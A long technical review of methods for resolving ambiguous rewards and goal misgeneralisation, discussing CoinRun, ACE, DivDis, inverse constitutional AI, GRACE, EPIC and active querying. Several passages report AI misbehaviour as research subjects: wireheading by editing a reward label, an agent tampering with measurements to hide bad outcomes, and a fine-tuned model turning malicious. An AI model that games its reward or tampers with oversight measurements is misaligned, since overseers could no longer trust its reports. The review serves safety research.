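Step 3 comes close to what he asked for, since nobody gave ACE a list of rewards or a feature called "coin". But people still contributed a good deal. They supplied levels in which the relevant change was the coin's position, and moving right through those levels happens to produce the most useful images, which show an agent passing a coin mid-level or reaching the end without one. If two goals had differed only on the left side of the level, the recorded data might not have shown the difference.

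### What the percentages mean

The team then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent, average of R₀ and R₁ | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| R₁, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong's team measures gains from 55.50% because any agent that travels right gets the coin in passing in about that share of levels. The paper's "more than four-fold improvement" is the ratio of the last gain to the standard agent's gain, 16.20 ÷ 3.63, or about 4.5. The agent collected only about a fifth more coins than the standard agent, since its success rate was 12.57 percentage points higher.

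The ratio is unstable because its denominator is small. If the untrained policy had been slightly better at dodging monsters and scored 58%, the same two trained agents would show a twelve-fold improvement. If it had scored 50%, the improvement would be 2.4-fold. The difference of 12.57 points stays the same, so it is the better summary.

The prudent agent already showed half of that difference, before anyone chose between the hypotheses. I think this is the most informative result in the table, because an agent could hardly gain 6 points from averaging in a second reward unless that reward was related to coins.

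The team gives one percentage for each agent and no margin of error in the text. With 50,000 levels, luck in the choice of levels could shift a score by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But retraining the same agent from a different random start can produce a different policy, and ACE might not find the coin every time. Without results from repeated runs, we can't tell how often the procedure works.

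### A wrong reward or a clumsy agent

The best agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. This may be because R₁ approximates the coin reward poorly and gives high scores to the wrong things, or low scores to coins in unusual places. Alternatively, R₁ may be adequate, but the agent may not be skilled enough to collect the reward. It may die on the way, or it may be bad at turning back, which it never had to do when every coin was at the right end of the level.

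Two comparisons that the paper doesn't report would help to separate these explanations. The first is an agent that gets the same 100,000 extra steps with the true coin reward. If it scored 73%, R₁ would be almost as good as the true reward, and lack of skill would explain most of the failures, whereas a score of 95% would suggest that R₁ caused them. The second is an agent that gets the extra steps with "right end" as its reward. The standard agent never practised on levels with moved coins, so some of the 12.57 points may come from practice, though 100,000 steps is probably too few for practice to explain much.

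It would also help to know how the agents failed. In the original experiment, Koch and colleagues counted the levels in which an agent ran to the end without the coin, which distinguishes agents that pursued the wrong goal from agents that died in a bad jump. Armstrong's team instead shows two levels. In the level where the standard agent got stuck at the right-hand wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In the other, the coin is close to some monsters. The standard agent stays stuck on the left, while the ACE agent heads straight for the coin, which it can reach before the monsters get near.

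Turning back is good evidence that the agent's goal has changed, because being better at running right would not make an agent turn back. But the researchers picked these levels, so a count of how often each agent turned back would be more convincing. The paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralisation, but the paper reports a partial success in one game, with one pair of goals that people already knew about.

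### Smiles and coloured bars

The team also tried ACE on pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. Networks learn a block of colour much more easily than an expression, yet ACE reportedly separated colour from expression. The team took this as a sign that ACE can overcome strong simplicity bias, but gave no accuracy figure for this example.

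A related benchmark uses pictures of faces with the word "happy" or "sad" written on them. Armstrong describes it as a toy model of wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to measure. If an AI's reward follows the text and it has learnt to edit that text, it can earn reward by writing "happy" across a frowning face.

Both tests have the same two limits. Researchers built the pictures from two features that a person can see at a glance. The tests also only cover smiling, which is a proxy for being happy. If everyone who smiles in the labelled and unlabelled pictures is happy, disagreement over those pictures can't separate "smiling" from "happy".

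### Extending a concept to new situations

Armstrong says that a model splinters when the features on which a goal depends no longer occur together, like the coin and the right end in the test levels. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to situations where this has happened. He applies the idea to changes of any size. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car. The concept of energy was kept, with some alterations, when physics moved from Newton to relativity. The concept of temperature split into the physicist's definition and the feeling that it is hot today, so a goal that depended on temperature would have to use one of them or compromise between them.

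Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, raised an objection. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing, so the world is always entering a state it has never been in before. Everything the person has done so far fits both "keep the balance high" and "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low", even though the two goals are opposites once the blockchain reaches that length.

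Armstrong replied that nothing in the person's behaviour suggests a reversal, and that people would say they don't want their values to flip for no reason, which is evidence about their values. He also argued that arbitrary changes cancel out. If tomorrow the balance is as likely to matter twice as much as not at all, its average weight is (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1, the same as today. This works only if the possible changes average out to the old value. A full reversal, with a weight of −1, needs an equally likely tripling to offset it, and assuming that the changes offset each other this way already assumes that the old value is the right place to start. Armstrong accepted that the problem is analogous to the problem of induction, which asks why the past should be a guide to the future. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the programmer must still define what counts as an arbitrary change.

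### The method as published in 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later published a version of the algorithm in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), which may differ from the one used in CoinRun. Like DivDis, it trains two heads that must both fit the labelled data, but it requires a different amount of disagreement on the unlabelled data.

Take ten unlabelled images that join a digit to a vehicle. Eight show familiar combinations, one shows a 0 with a truck, and one shows a 1 with a car. Call the two labels 0 and 1, so that the digit head and the vehicle head should answer "0, 1" on the first odd image and "1, 0" on the second. The designer sets a lower bound on how common each kind of conflict is, say 10%. In each training step, the program then does the following:

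- It finds the 10% of images, here one image, to which the heads together give the highest probability of "0, 1", and trains them to give that answer with more confidence.
- It does the same for "1, 0".
- It leaves the other eight images alone.

The penalty on a chosen image is −ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two heads assign to their target answers. It is 1.39 if both probabilities are 50% and 0.10 if both are 95%. Heads therefore can't avoid the penalty by staying undecided, as they can in DivDis.

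Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of heads can reach a penalty of zero if the bounds are no higher than the true shares of conflicting images. DivDis and D-BAT each allow this at only one rate of conflict. ACE is therefore better suited to unlabelled data from ordinary use, where conflicts may be rare. If the designer had set the bounds at 20%, however, the correct pair would have been penalised, because the bounds would have required two "0, 1" images and only one exists.

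A low penalty doesn't show that the heads are the right ones, because one head could copy the other and reverse its answer on one arbitrary image of each kind. The paper acknowledges that heads may come to disagree over unrelated features while still doing well on the labelled data. Filan's blockchain example illustrates the same problem with arbitrary dates instead of images.

On standard Waterbirds, where the labelled images include a few birds on the wrong background, the choice of bound made a large difference:

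| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 10% in total | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, bound of 50% in total | 70.9% | 90.7% |

The lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs. The last column is more impressive. It shows that the second head had learnt the background properly instead of some mixture, which matters for anyone who wants a set of candidates. To choose the bound without test labels, Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. They admit that their threshold for "noticeably" is somewhat ad hoc, and they used test results to set it.

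Their last experiment is closer to a safety problem. A model has to judge from several measurements whether an AI agent's actions had a good outcome. In the trusted data, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are as hard to separate as the coin and the right end. In the untrusted data, the agent sometimes tampers with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. ACE had to learn both concepts from labelled trusted data and unlabelled untrusted data. Because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, the researchers specified that the concepts conflict only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. This also settles which head is the intended one.

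On one of two data sets, ACE came within 1% of the best existing method. On the other, it trailed that method but clearly beat the simpler ones. The best method looks for measurements that contradict one another, so it depends on the agent sometimes making mistakes when it tampers. ACE doesn't depend on such mistakes. The models were small, with 350 million and about a billion parameters. The untrusted cases were also harder in general, which gives the heads something irrelevant to disagree about.

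These are all classifiers, and the 2025 paper contains no experiments on agents, in CoinRun or elsewhere. It also isn't an independent check on the CoinRun paper, because the two share four authors and Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, funded part of the 2025 work.

### Several policies in place of several rewards

Armstrong had also been willing to accept several policies instead of several reward functions. He thought policies would probably be easier to learn, but that rewards would be easier to combine. For example, in the five-cell corridor with the coin in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, averaging the "coin" and "right end" rewards gives an agent that visits both. Choosing at random between the two policies at every step gives an agent that wanders back and forth.

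There was already a way to train many policies at once. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, wanted agents that could cope with a change such as an obstacle or a broken motor. Their example is a walker who remembers several paths through a forest and so has an alternative when the shortest is blocked. At the start of each episode, the program draws a number z and gives it to the agent, which learns a different policy for each z. The reward at every step is

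r + α × (ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)),

where r is the ordinary task reward, p(z) is the probability of drawing z, and q(z | s) is the probability that a second network gives to the correct z after seeing only the situation s. The second term is a bonus for being recognisable, and α is its weight. A policy gets the bonus only if its total task reward is within a set margin of the best achievable, so it can't become distinctive by neglecting the task.

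With two policies, p(z) is 0.5. If the second network always assigns probability 1 to the correct policy, the bonus before weighting is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69 per step. If it assigns 0.5 to each, the bonus is zero. In a corridor with two lanes and the coin still at the right end, two coin-seeking policies, one in the upper lane and one in the lower, get the full bonus wherever their lanes differ. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the right end, both in the upper lane, visit the same cells in training and get no bonus. The bonus depends on which cells the policies visit, so it gives no incentive to find different goals that produce the same route.

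Kumar and colleagues prove that each of these nearly optimal policies would be the best one in some altered environment, possibly with another reward. That is useful for robustness, but it doesn't mean that each policy expresses a goal anybody might have intended. Their way of choosing a policy also wouldn't work in CoinRun, because the agent has to try each policy once in the new environment and keep the one that earns the most reward, and Armstrong's agent never saw the reward there.

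One could instead give the bonus for differences on levels with moved coins, while still requiring every policy to do well on the original levels. This would at least allow one policy to learn to get the coin and another to learn to reach the right end. But two policies that both ignore the coin would earn just as large a bonus if one jumped all the way to the wall and the other stayed on the ground, so a tester would still have to watch whether either goes back for the coin.

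## Candidate rewards written in words or code

A language model can propose candidate rewards as sentences or short programs. People can read a reward such as "prefer the longer answer" and object to it before training an agent on it. By contrast, someone who trains several policies has to watch each one act to work out which goal its behavior fits, and the heads of a diversified network are no easier to interpret.

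A language model also starts with concepts from its training text. That text covers coins and the edges of screens, so the model has some basis for treating them as separate things. Unlike ACE, it could in principle name both goals in CoinRun after seeing only the original levels.

### Six comparisons

Suppose a person has compared two answers to a question six times, and the preferred answer was always both longer and more accurate. A program could look for candidate rewards as follows:

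1. It shows a language model the comparisons and asks for several explanations of each choice.
2. It turns each explanation into a scoring rule, which is either a sentence for a language model to apply or a piece of code.
3. It applies every rule to all six comparisons and discards the rules that do not fit.
4. It groups rules that amount to the same thing and keeps one from each group.

| Proposed rule | Right | Wrong | Doesn't apply | Outcome |
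|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 6 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Prefer the answer with more words | 6 | 0 | 0 | Duplicate |
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 6 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Prefer the more polite answer | 3 | 1 | 2 | Discard |
| Prefer a numbered list | 1 | 0 | 5 | Discard |

"Prefer length" and "prefer accuracy" each fit all six comparisons. To separate them, the person could compare a 30-word answer without errors and a 200-word answer with three errors. Choosing the short one would rule out "prefer length", but a single question rarely leaves only one candidate. Here, a mixed rule that gives one point per 100 words and subtracts one per error would also fit all seven comparisons, since it scores the short answer at 0.3 and the long one at −1.

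Six comparisons are also too few to rule out coincidences. An unrelated rule that prefers one option in every comparison has a 1 in 64 chance of fitting all six, so about six out of 400 such rules would fit by chance. Language models help because they are unlikely to propose most of the silly rules. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People suppose that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet.

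### A list of principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) carry out most of this procedure in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a language model follows when it judges text. Their program asks a model to explain each comparison with principles, groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. It then asks a model to judge every comparison by each principle, and returns the few principles whose correct judgments most outnumber their incorrect ones.

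They tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers. In the harder version, they reversed every choice, so that a model would have to go against its own habits. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of 65 new reversed choices. Without the constitution, it agreed with 27%. When they removed the testing and filtering of principles, performance dropped on every data set they tried, and agreement with the reversed choices was no better than chance, so a language model's first explanations are evidently not reliable enough to use unchecked.

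The program returns one combined explanation rather than several competing ones. That suits one of their artificial data sets, in which ten comparisons favour cats over dogs, ten favour green over blue and ten favour lemon over raspberry ice cream. A good constitution for these data needs all three principles. But in the six comparisons, length and accuracy would have six net votes each, so both could end up in the constitution. A model judging the short accurate answer against the long inaccurate one would then have conflicting instructions. It would choose one of the answers without anyone learning that the data don't determine which principle should take priority.

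Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that they can't tell which principles people used. Their program could be adapted to return several candidates because it records the votes for each principle separately. It could report every principle that explains the choices on its own, instead of ranking the principles.

That would work for the six comparisons but not for most real data, where no single principle fits nearly all the choices. In 7,490 comparisons from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the raters' choices in 58% of those. Rival candidates would have to be whole constitutions that predict the choices about equally well. One could run the program several times and look for new pairs on which the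 resulting constitutions disagree.

### Features that predict a choice

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a network to find the differences between answers and then a language model to describe them. They subtract one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. This small network has 32 features and learns to rebuild each difference from the few that are active, about four per pair. A language model is then given five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

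These features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672 across seven data sets, where guessing would score 0.5. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its gain over guessing. In 60.4% of cases, at least one active feature also matched the explanation an annotator had written, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

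The features, like the weights that *The Alignment Auditor* infers, are parts of one weighted sum. This method would probably not even list both candidates in the six comparisons. It controls for length, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

One of their findings does have two rival explanations. In a data set called Community Alignment, the program found that annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability had been irrelevant to the questions, an explanation the program had not produced. The annotators might instead have disliked the subject, but three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. "Avoid sustainability" and "avoid irrelevant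 topics" both fit such comparisons, and they conflict when somebody asks for an eco-friendly holiday.

The features have already been useful for safety. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, the strongest preference was against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. This shows that people can act on a reward's contents once they can read them. It isn't evidence about ambiguity, because the data did contain the preference they corrected.

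### Rewards as programs

When an agent's situation comes as structured data, a candidate reward can be a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model situations from expert and random behaviour and prompts it to write Python functions that score the expert's situations higher. The method measures how well each function does this, then shows the model the functions along with situations they score badly. The model writes improved versions, the method keeps the best functions, and the cycle repeats.

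They tested this on 20 levels of BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent has to find objects and open doors. Eight expert runs per task were enough to produce functions that perfectly separated expert situations from the others. Agents trained on these functions often did as well as agents trained on the true reward. On a mixture of tasks, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, an older method that used 2,000 expert runs per task.

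One exception was a new level where the agent had to open a matching door. An agent trained on the inferred reward succeeded there 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward. The inferred function may have rewarded the wrong thing, or it may have been right but harder to learn from. Either way, it worked less well for training than the true reward, even though it separated the recorded examples perfectly.

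*GRACE* maintains a population of reward functions during its search but returns only the one with the highest score. If the data came from CoinRun, one function might check whether the agent is at the coin and another whether it is in the last column. Both would separate the recorded situations perfectly, so there would be no good reason to return one rather than the other. Sapora and colleagues can also train an agent on the current best function and add the agent's experience to the data, but this wouldn't distinguish the two functions in levels where the coin never moves.

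Keeping every function with a top score would be an easy change. Many of them would be the same rule written differently, so the program would have to compare their outputs on new situations, as Lee and colleagues do with classifiers. This comparison takes little work with code, because a person can edit the grid, put the coin in the middle and run all the functions on it without training an agent.

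### Letting people correct the reasons

In the newest of these methods, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask people directly which explanation is right. They first contrast what a language model learns through training with what it can put into words. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, even claiming that AI should enslave humans. Few people would draw that lesson from programming examples. But the researchers report that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain choices in words.

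Their program prompts a model for reasons to choose each option in a pair, so this step does not require data on which one a person picked. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. After each choice, the program shows the person what it would infer about their preferences. The person can remove an inference or change its strength, and the program uses these corrections when it estimates how much each dimension matters to them.

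In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, limiting inference to the named dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than limiting it to random ones. Corrections could improve the predictions further and made participants more likely to endorse the inferred profile.

This method also produces one weighted sum, but the person's corrections can distinguish between rival candidates without a new comparison. After the six choices, the person might see "you like longer answers" and "you like more accurate answers", and remove the first. However, people are often wrong about why they chose something. Someone swayed by length may sincerely say they care only about accuracy. This may be acceptable in a reward, or even preferable, if designers want to know what people endorse rather than what sways them.

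A related approach in robotics, *Masked IRL* (2025), combines spoken or written commands with demonstrations, because either can be ambiguous by itself. It too learns a single reward function, which takes the command as an input.

### How many explanations a model finds

All of this depends on the language model proposing the intended reward. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how completely language models list the possible explanations of a set of observations. They used puzzles, none of them about rewards, for which a program can work out every valid answer. In one, the model is told which parts of a network respond when another part is disturbed, and has to propose wiring diagrams that would produce those responses.

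The best models found nearly all the answers to small puzzles. The researchers then gave three of them a larger puzzle, in which 160 wiring diagrams fit the data, and allowed each model 160 attempts. Every diagram the models proposed fit the data, so a test that checked only fit would have given them perfect scores. But GPT-5 found only 71.2% of the 160 diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4% and Grok-4 57.7%, because they used their remaining attempts on diagrams they had already proposed.

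The missing answers tended to be the complicated ones. In a puzzle about logical rules, none of the seven models tested found a valid rule with more than three operators, though there were many. Tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably help. Asking for rules of each length in turn helped some models, and Grok-4 then found 17.2% of the complicated rules. But the overall share of rules that DeepSeek-R1 found fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may miss fewer.

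Simplicity bias therefore also affects candidates written in words or code, though in a different form. It does little harm when the candidates are "coin" and "right end", which are both short and familiar. An intended reward with several conditions and exceptions is more likely to be missing from the list, and a designer who sees ten sensible proposals may not suspect that it is missing.

### Armstrong's condition

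Taken literally, Armstrong's condition of no previous knowledge of the setting rules out a language model, because previous knowledge is what the model contributes. CoinRun would be an especially poor test because its two candidate rewards, for reaching the coin and for reaching the right end of the level, are a standard example in writing about AI safety. A model could name both from memory without inferring anything from the data.

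A fairer test would use an unfamiliar game with invented objects. Sapora and colleagues partly did this by adding three levels of their own to BabyAI and giving the model no description of the environment. But the model still received images of the grid, and doors and keys were already familiar from its training.

But when the setting resembles something in its training data, a language model spares people the work of thinking up the candidates, which was Armstrong's main concern. Diversification also depends on what its network has already learned, though less heavily. This dependence matters most for an AI system that acts in ways people have not written about, because the familiar explanations could all be wrong.

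### What a sentence leaves out

A written principle produces scores only when a model applies it, so the reward consists of both the principle and the model. The same words can therefore produce different rewards with different models. On the reversed AlpacaEval choices, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when it applied the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o.

Two candidates with different wording can act as the same reward if the model misapplies one of them. Suppose the model applying "prefer the more accurate answer" can't check the facts and tends to trust detailed answers. It will then choose the long inaccurate answer over the short accurate one, just as "prefer the longer answer" would. Before asking a person to compare two such answers, it is worth running both rules on them to check that the rules disagree.

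Descriptions of features can be imprecise too. Movva and colleagues had a language model apply each description to 300 further pairs, and its judgements correlated with the features at only 0.33 on average. They kept only the descriptions with a statistically significant match, about 20 of the 32 for each data set. Code avoids this problem because it computes exactly what is written, although a function called "reached_coin" might still check only the agent's column.

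Some rewards may have no short description. The readable features didn't capture a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, and some of that third may be judgement that can't be put into a few phrases. Programs also have trouble with complex inputs. *GRACE* did less well on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to remain better with raw images.

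Short lists can also leave out the rules that matter most for safety. By default, *Inverse Constitutional AI* discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, to avoid rules that are too specific. In one data set that Movva and colleagues studied, whether an answer helped with a violent or illegal request made a difference in only 9% of the pairs. A rule against such help could fit every comparison it applied to and still fall below the cutoff.

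## Testing the candidates and finding out which one is meant

Ten candidate rewards may all express the same goal, and the goal the designers intended may not be among them. Both problems are worth checking for before choosing a candidate, whether the candidates are network outputs, programs or sentences.

### Do the candidates really differ?

The direct check is to work out the best policy for each candidate in many situations, including unusual ones, and see whether the policies ever differ. A program can do this exactly in a small corridor, but in a larger environment it has to train a policy for each candidate. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out two ways this can mislead. Training may go badly under a good reward, so that equivalent candidates seem to differ. Candidates that produce the same behaviour in the tested environment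 may also differ elsewhere, as the candidates 0.8, 0, 1 and 0, 0.5, 1 did when a door blocked the way to cell 3.

Their alternative is to compare the reward functions themselves. The measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it gives a distance between 0 and 1. It begins by removing potential shaping, which it does by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

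Here the agent takes action a in state s and enters state s′. Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. Shaping raises the reward for entering a high-potential state and lowers the reward for leaving it. Adding the discounted average reward for leaving s′ cancels the first effect, and subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the second. The last term removes any constant.

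In the three-cell corridor, the original reward was 1 for each step spent in cell 3, and shaping made it hard to read. When every cell is equally likely in the random draws, the original and shaped rewards have the same standard form.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 1, to 2 | 0 | 9 | −0.3 |
| Right from 2, to 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Right from 3, staying in 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
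| Left from 1, staying in 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Left from 2, to 1 | 0 | −10 | −0.3 |
| Left from 3, to 2 | 1 | −10 | −0.3 |

The goal is now obvious, because every move that ends in cell 3 gets 0.6 and every other move gets −0.3.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two rewards over a chosen collection of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, exact opposites 1 and uncorrelated rewards about 0.71. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the distance. If the collection contains every move from any cell to any other, the distance between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) is 0.26, and the distance between (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) is 0.64. All three rewards make walking right the best policy in the ordinary corridor, so two candidates can be far apart and still have the same best policy in a particular environment.

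If the distance between two rewards is small, confusing them should do little harm. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times the distance, even in environments nobody has seen, as long as the collection of moves covers what the agents do there. But for the reward 0, 0, 1 the constant is more than 1,600, while the worst possible regret in the corridor is 9, so the guarantee is informative only for distances below about 0.005.

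*STARC* (2023), which sets out a general family of such measures, proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound. A measure is sound if a small distance always guarantees a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC fails this test if, for example, one reward gives 1 for arriving in cell 3, another gives 1 for arriving in cell 1, and both give 1,000 for jumping straight from cell 1 to cell 3, which is impossible. The 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the distance is under 0.002 even though an agent would go to opposite ends under the two rewards.

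Impossible moves also cause trouble for rewards learned by neural networks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates these rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. It seems best to compute the distance over moves that could really happen, use it to find likely duplicates, and confirm the important cases by comparing policies.

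Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping learned rewards by distance and putting more trust in the larger groups, since several methods arrived at about the same answer. This is reasonable if the methods make unrelated mistakes. But networks that share a simplicity bias make related mistakes, and the ten networks that all relied on the handwritten digit would have formed a very large group and been trusted more as a result.

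### Is the intended reward on the list?

Fit to the training data can't be used to tell which candidate is meant, because every candidate fits. Holding back some of the data for testing doesn't help either because, as Lee and colleagues observe, any two functions that are nearly perfect on one kind of data make nearly identical predictions on new examples of that kind. A list could contain "right end" five times, omit "coin", and still pass every such test.

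Designers can, however, test the method that produced the list. They take a task whose intended reward they know, build training data that a proxy fits equally well, and see whether the method recovers the intended reward. The experiment with images made of four small pictures was a test of this sort. The rule based on the colour photograph hardly appeared in any head, and the researchers could notice this only because they had built the rule into the data themselves.

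A method that recovers the planted reward in 20 out of 20 tests could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger problem is that people plant rewards they can think of, and these tend to be short and familiar. A method could recover every simple planted reward, such as a reward for collecting a coin, and still miss one with six conditions. Planting rewards of increasing complexity and recording where the method begins to fail would be more informative, though somebody would then have to judge whether the intended reward is simple enough for the method to recover.

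### Independent candidates that span the rest

Armstrong hoped for a set of simple, independent candidates from which one could build every other plausible reward. Neither requirement has a satisfactory general definition yet.

Building every reward from a set of candidates is easy if the set can be large. In the three-cell corridor, any reward that depends on the cell is a weighted sum of "be in cell 1", "be in cell 2" and "be in cell 3". Doing the same in CoinRun takes one candidate for each possible screen, which is useless to a person choosing between them. Armstrong wanted a small set that still suffices. Whether a set suffices depends on which rewards count as plausible. "Coin" and "right end" can be combined in many ways, but no combination gives "reach the coin without hurting a monster".

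Whether two reward functions are independent depends on the levels used to compare them, even if the functions themselves stay the same. In the corridor of five cells, suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any cell. If the coin is always in cell 5, "coin" and "right end" have an EPIC distance of 0. If the coin is also equally likely to be in any cell, their correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71.

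Independence may also be the wrong requirement in the cases that matter most. In a group of 100 people where 60 are happy and smile, 2 fake a smile and 38 are unhappy and don't smile, the rewards "people are happy" and "people look happy on camera" have a correlation of 0.96. A method that requires independent candidates would avoid this pair, although it is the pair Armstrong was worried about. Asking for candidates that differ in a few important situations seems closer to what he needs, but someone would have to define which situations are important.

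### Asking where the candidates disagree

Once the list is in reasonable shape, the obvious way to choose is to ask a person about a situation where the candidates give different answers. In DivDis, the program computes for every unlabelled image

Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

where fᵢ(x) is the probability that head i gives to the answer "yes". It asks for labels on the images with the highest totals and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Suppose two heads give 97% and 98% to a familiar image of a 0 with a car, and 96% and 3% to a 0 with a truck. The differences are 0.01 and 0.93, so the program asks about the truck.

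On the images that join digits to vehicles, Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough to find the better head. They normally used 16 on real photographs. On two fully correlated data sets, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128. Labelling images at random took more labels, since many of them are images on which the heads agree, but it has the advantage that people can do the labelling in advance. Sometimes no label is necessary. Somebody who knows that the vehicle matters could choose a head by looking at which pixels each one relied on in a single training image. (The choice between two pictures in CoinRun was also a question of this kind.)

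With more candidates, a good question splits them evenly. Suppose eight candidates each give a confident yes or no. A question that divides them four against four produces 16 pairs that disagree, while one that isolates a single candidate produces 7. The DivDis score therefore favours the even split, at least when the candidates are confident.

If each yes/no question halves the set, three questions reduce eight candidates to one, and N candidates take about log₂ N questions. Ten questions are enough for 1,000 candidates. No scheme of yes/no questions can guarantee fewer, because q answers have only 2^q possible patterns and each candidate must have a different pattern. If each question separates only one candidate from the rest, eight candidates may take seven questions.

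This calculation assumes that suitable questions exist and that the answers are always correct. If a person answers correctly 90% of the time, all three answers are right in only 73% of cases. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 92% if the mistakes are independent, but it doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

The calculation also assumes that the intended reward is among the eight. If it isn't, each answer still removes half of the set, and the procedure ends with a single candidate and no indication that it is wrong. A few more questions may reveal the mistake. A candidate unrelated to the person's wishes would match their answers to three further yes/no questions by chance only one time in eight, but one that is close to the intended reward could match many more.

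### Watching the same person somewhere else

People may find it easier to act than to answer questions about rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer chooses an environment, watches a person act in it, and then chooses another. Each environment gives its own set of feasible rewards, and the person's reward must lie in all of these sets.

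No choice of environments rules out rescaled versions of the person's reward, or the all-zero reward. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and argue that the part due to scale is superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because it comes from not having watched the person in the right environments. They show that an observer who can freely choose the outcomes of the available actions can remove this ambiguity with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

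A three-cell example suggests why so few experiments are enough. Suppose we know which cell a person likes best and which they like least, and we set the rewards for those cells to 1 and 0. Only the third cell's reward, x, is unknown. We build an environment with two buttons. The first keeps the person in the third cell forever, and the second keeps them forever in either the best cell, with probability p, or the worst. They press the first button if x is greater than p. If we start with p at one half and use each choice to halve the range of possible values for x, ten experiments locate x to within 0.001.

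Few experimenters can arrange lotteries over everything a person cares about. Amin and Singh show that an observer limited to a fixed set of environments can come close to the best possible plan by picking the most informative one at each step. The environments can be ordinary, such as different mazes for a mouse or different terrain for a driver. In CoinRun, an experimenter would put the coin in the middle of a level and watch a person play.

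Their result requires the person to act optimally in every environment, so an observer who doesn't know how well the person plans still faces the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The result also depends on the environments changing. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity persists in a single task even when the person can actively help the agent learn, and likewise proposes several tasks as the remedy.

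### Letting an adversary choose the levels

An agent that receives its rewards directly can also benefit from changed environments, but ordinary training makes poor use of them when they are rare. If 2% of levels have the coin in cell 1, always walking right costs only 0.016 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tackle this by having an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for the mix of levels Λ on which the policy π has the highest regret G, and training looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

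min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

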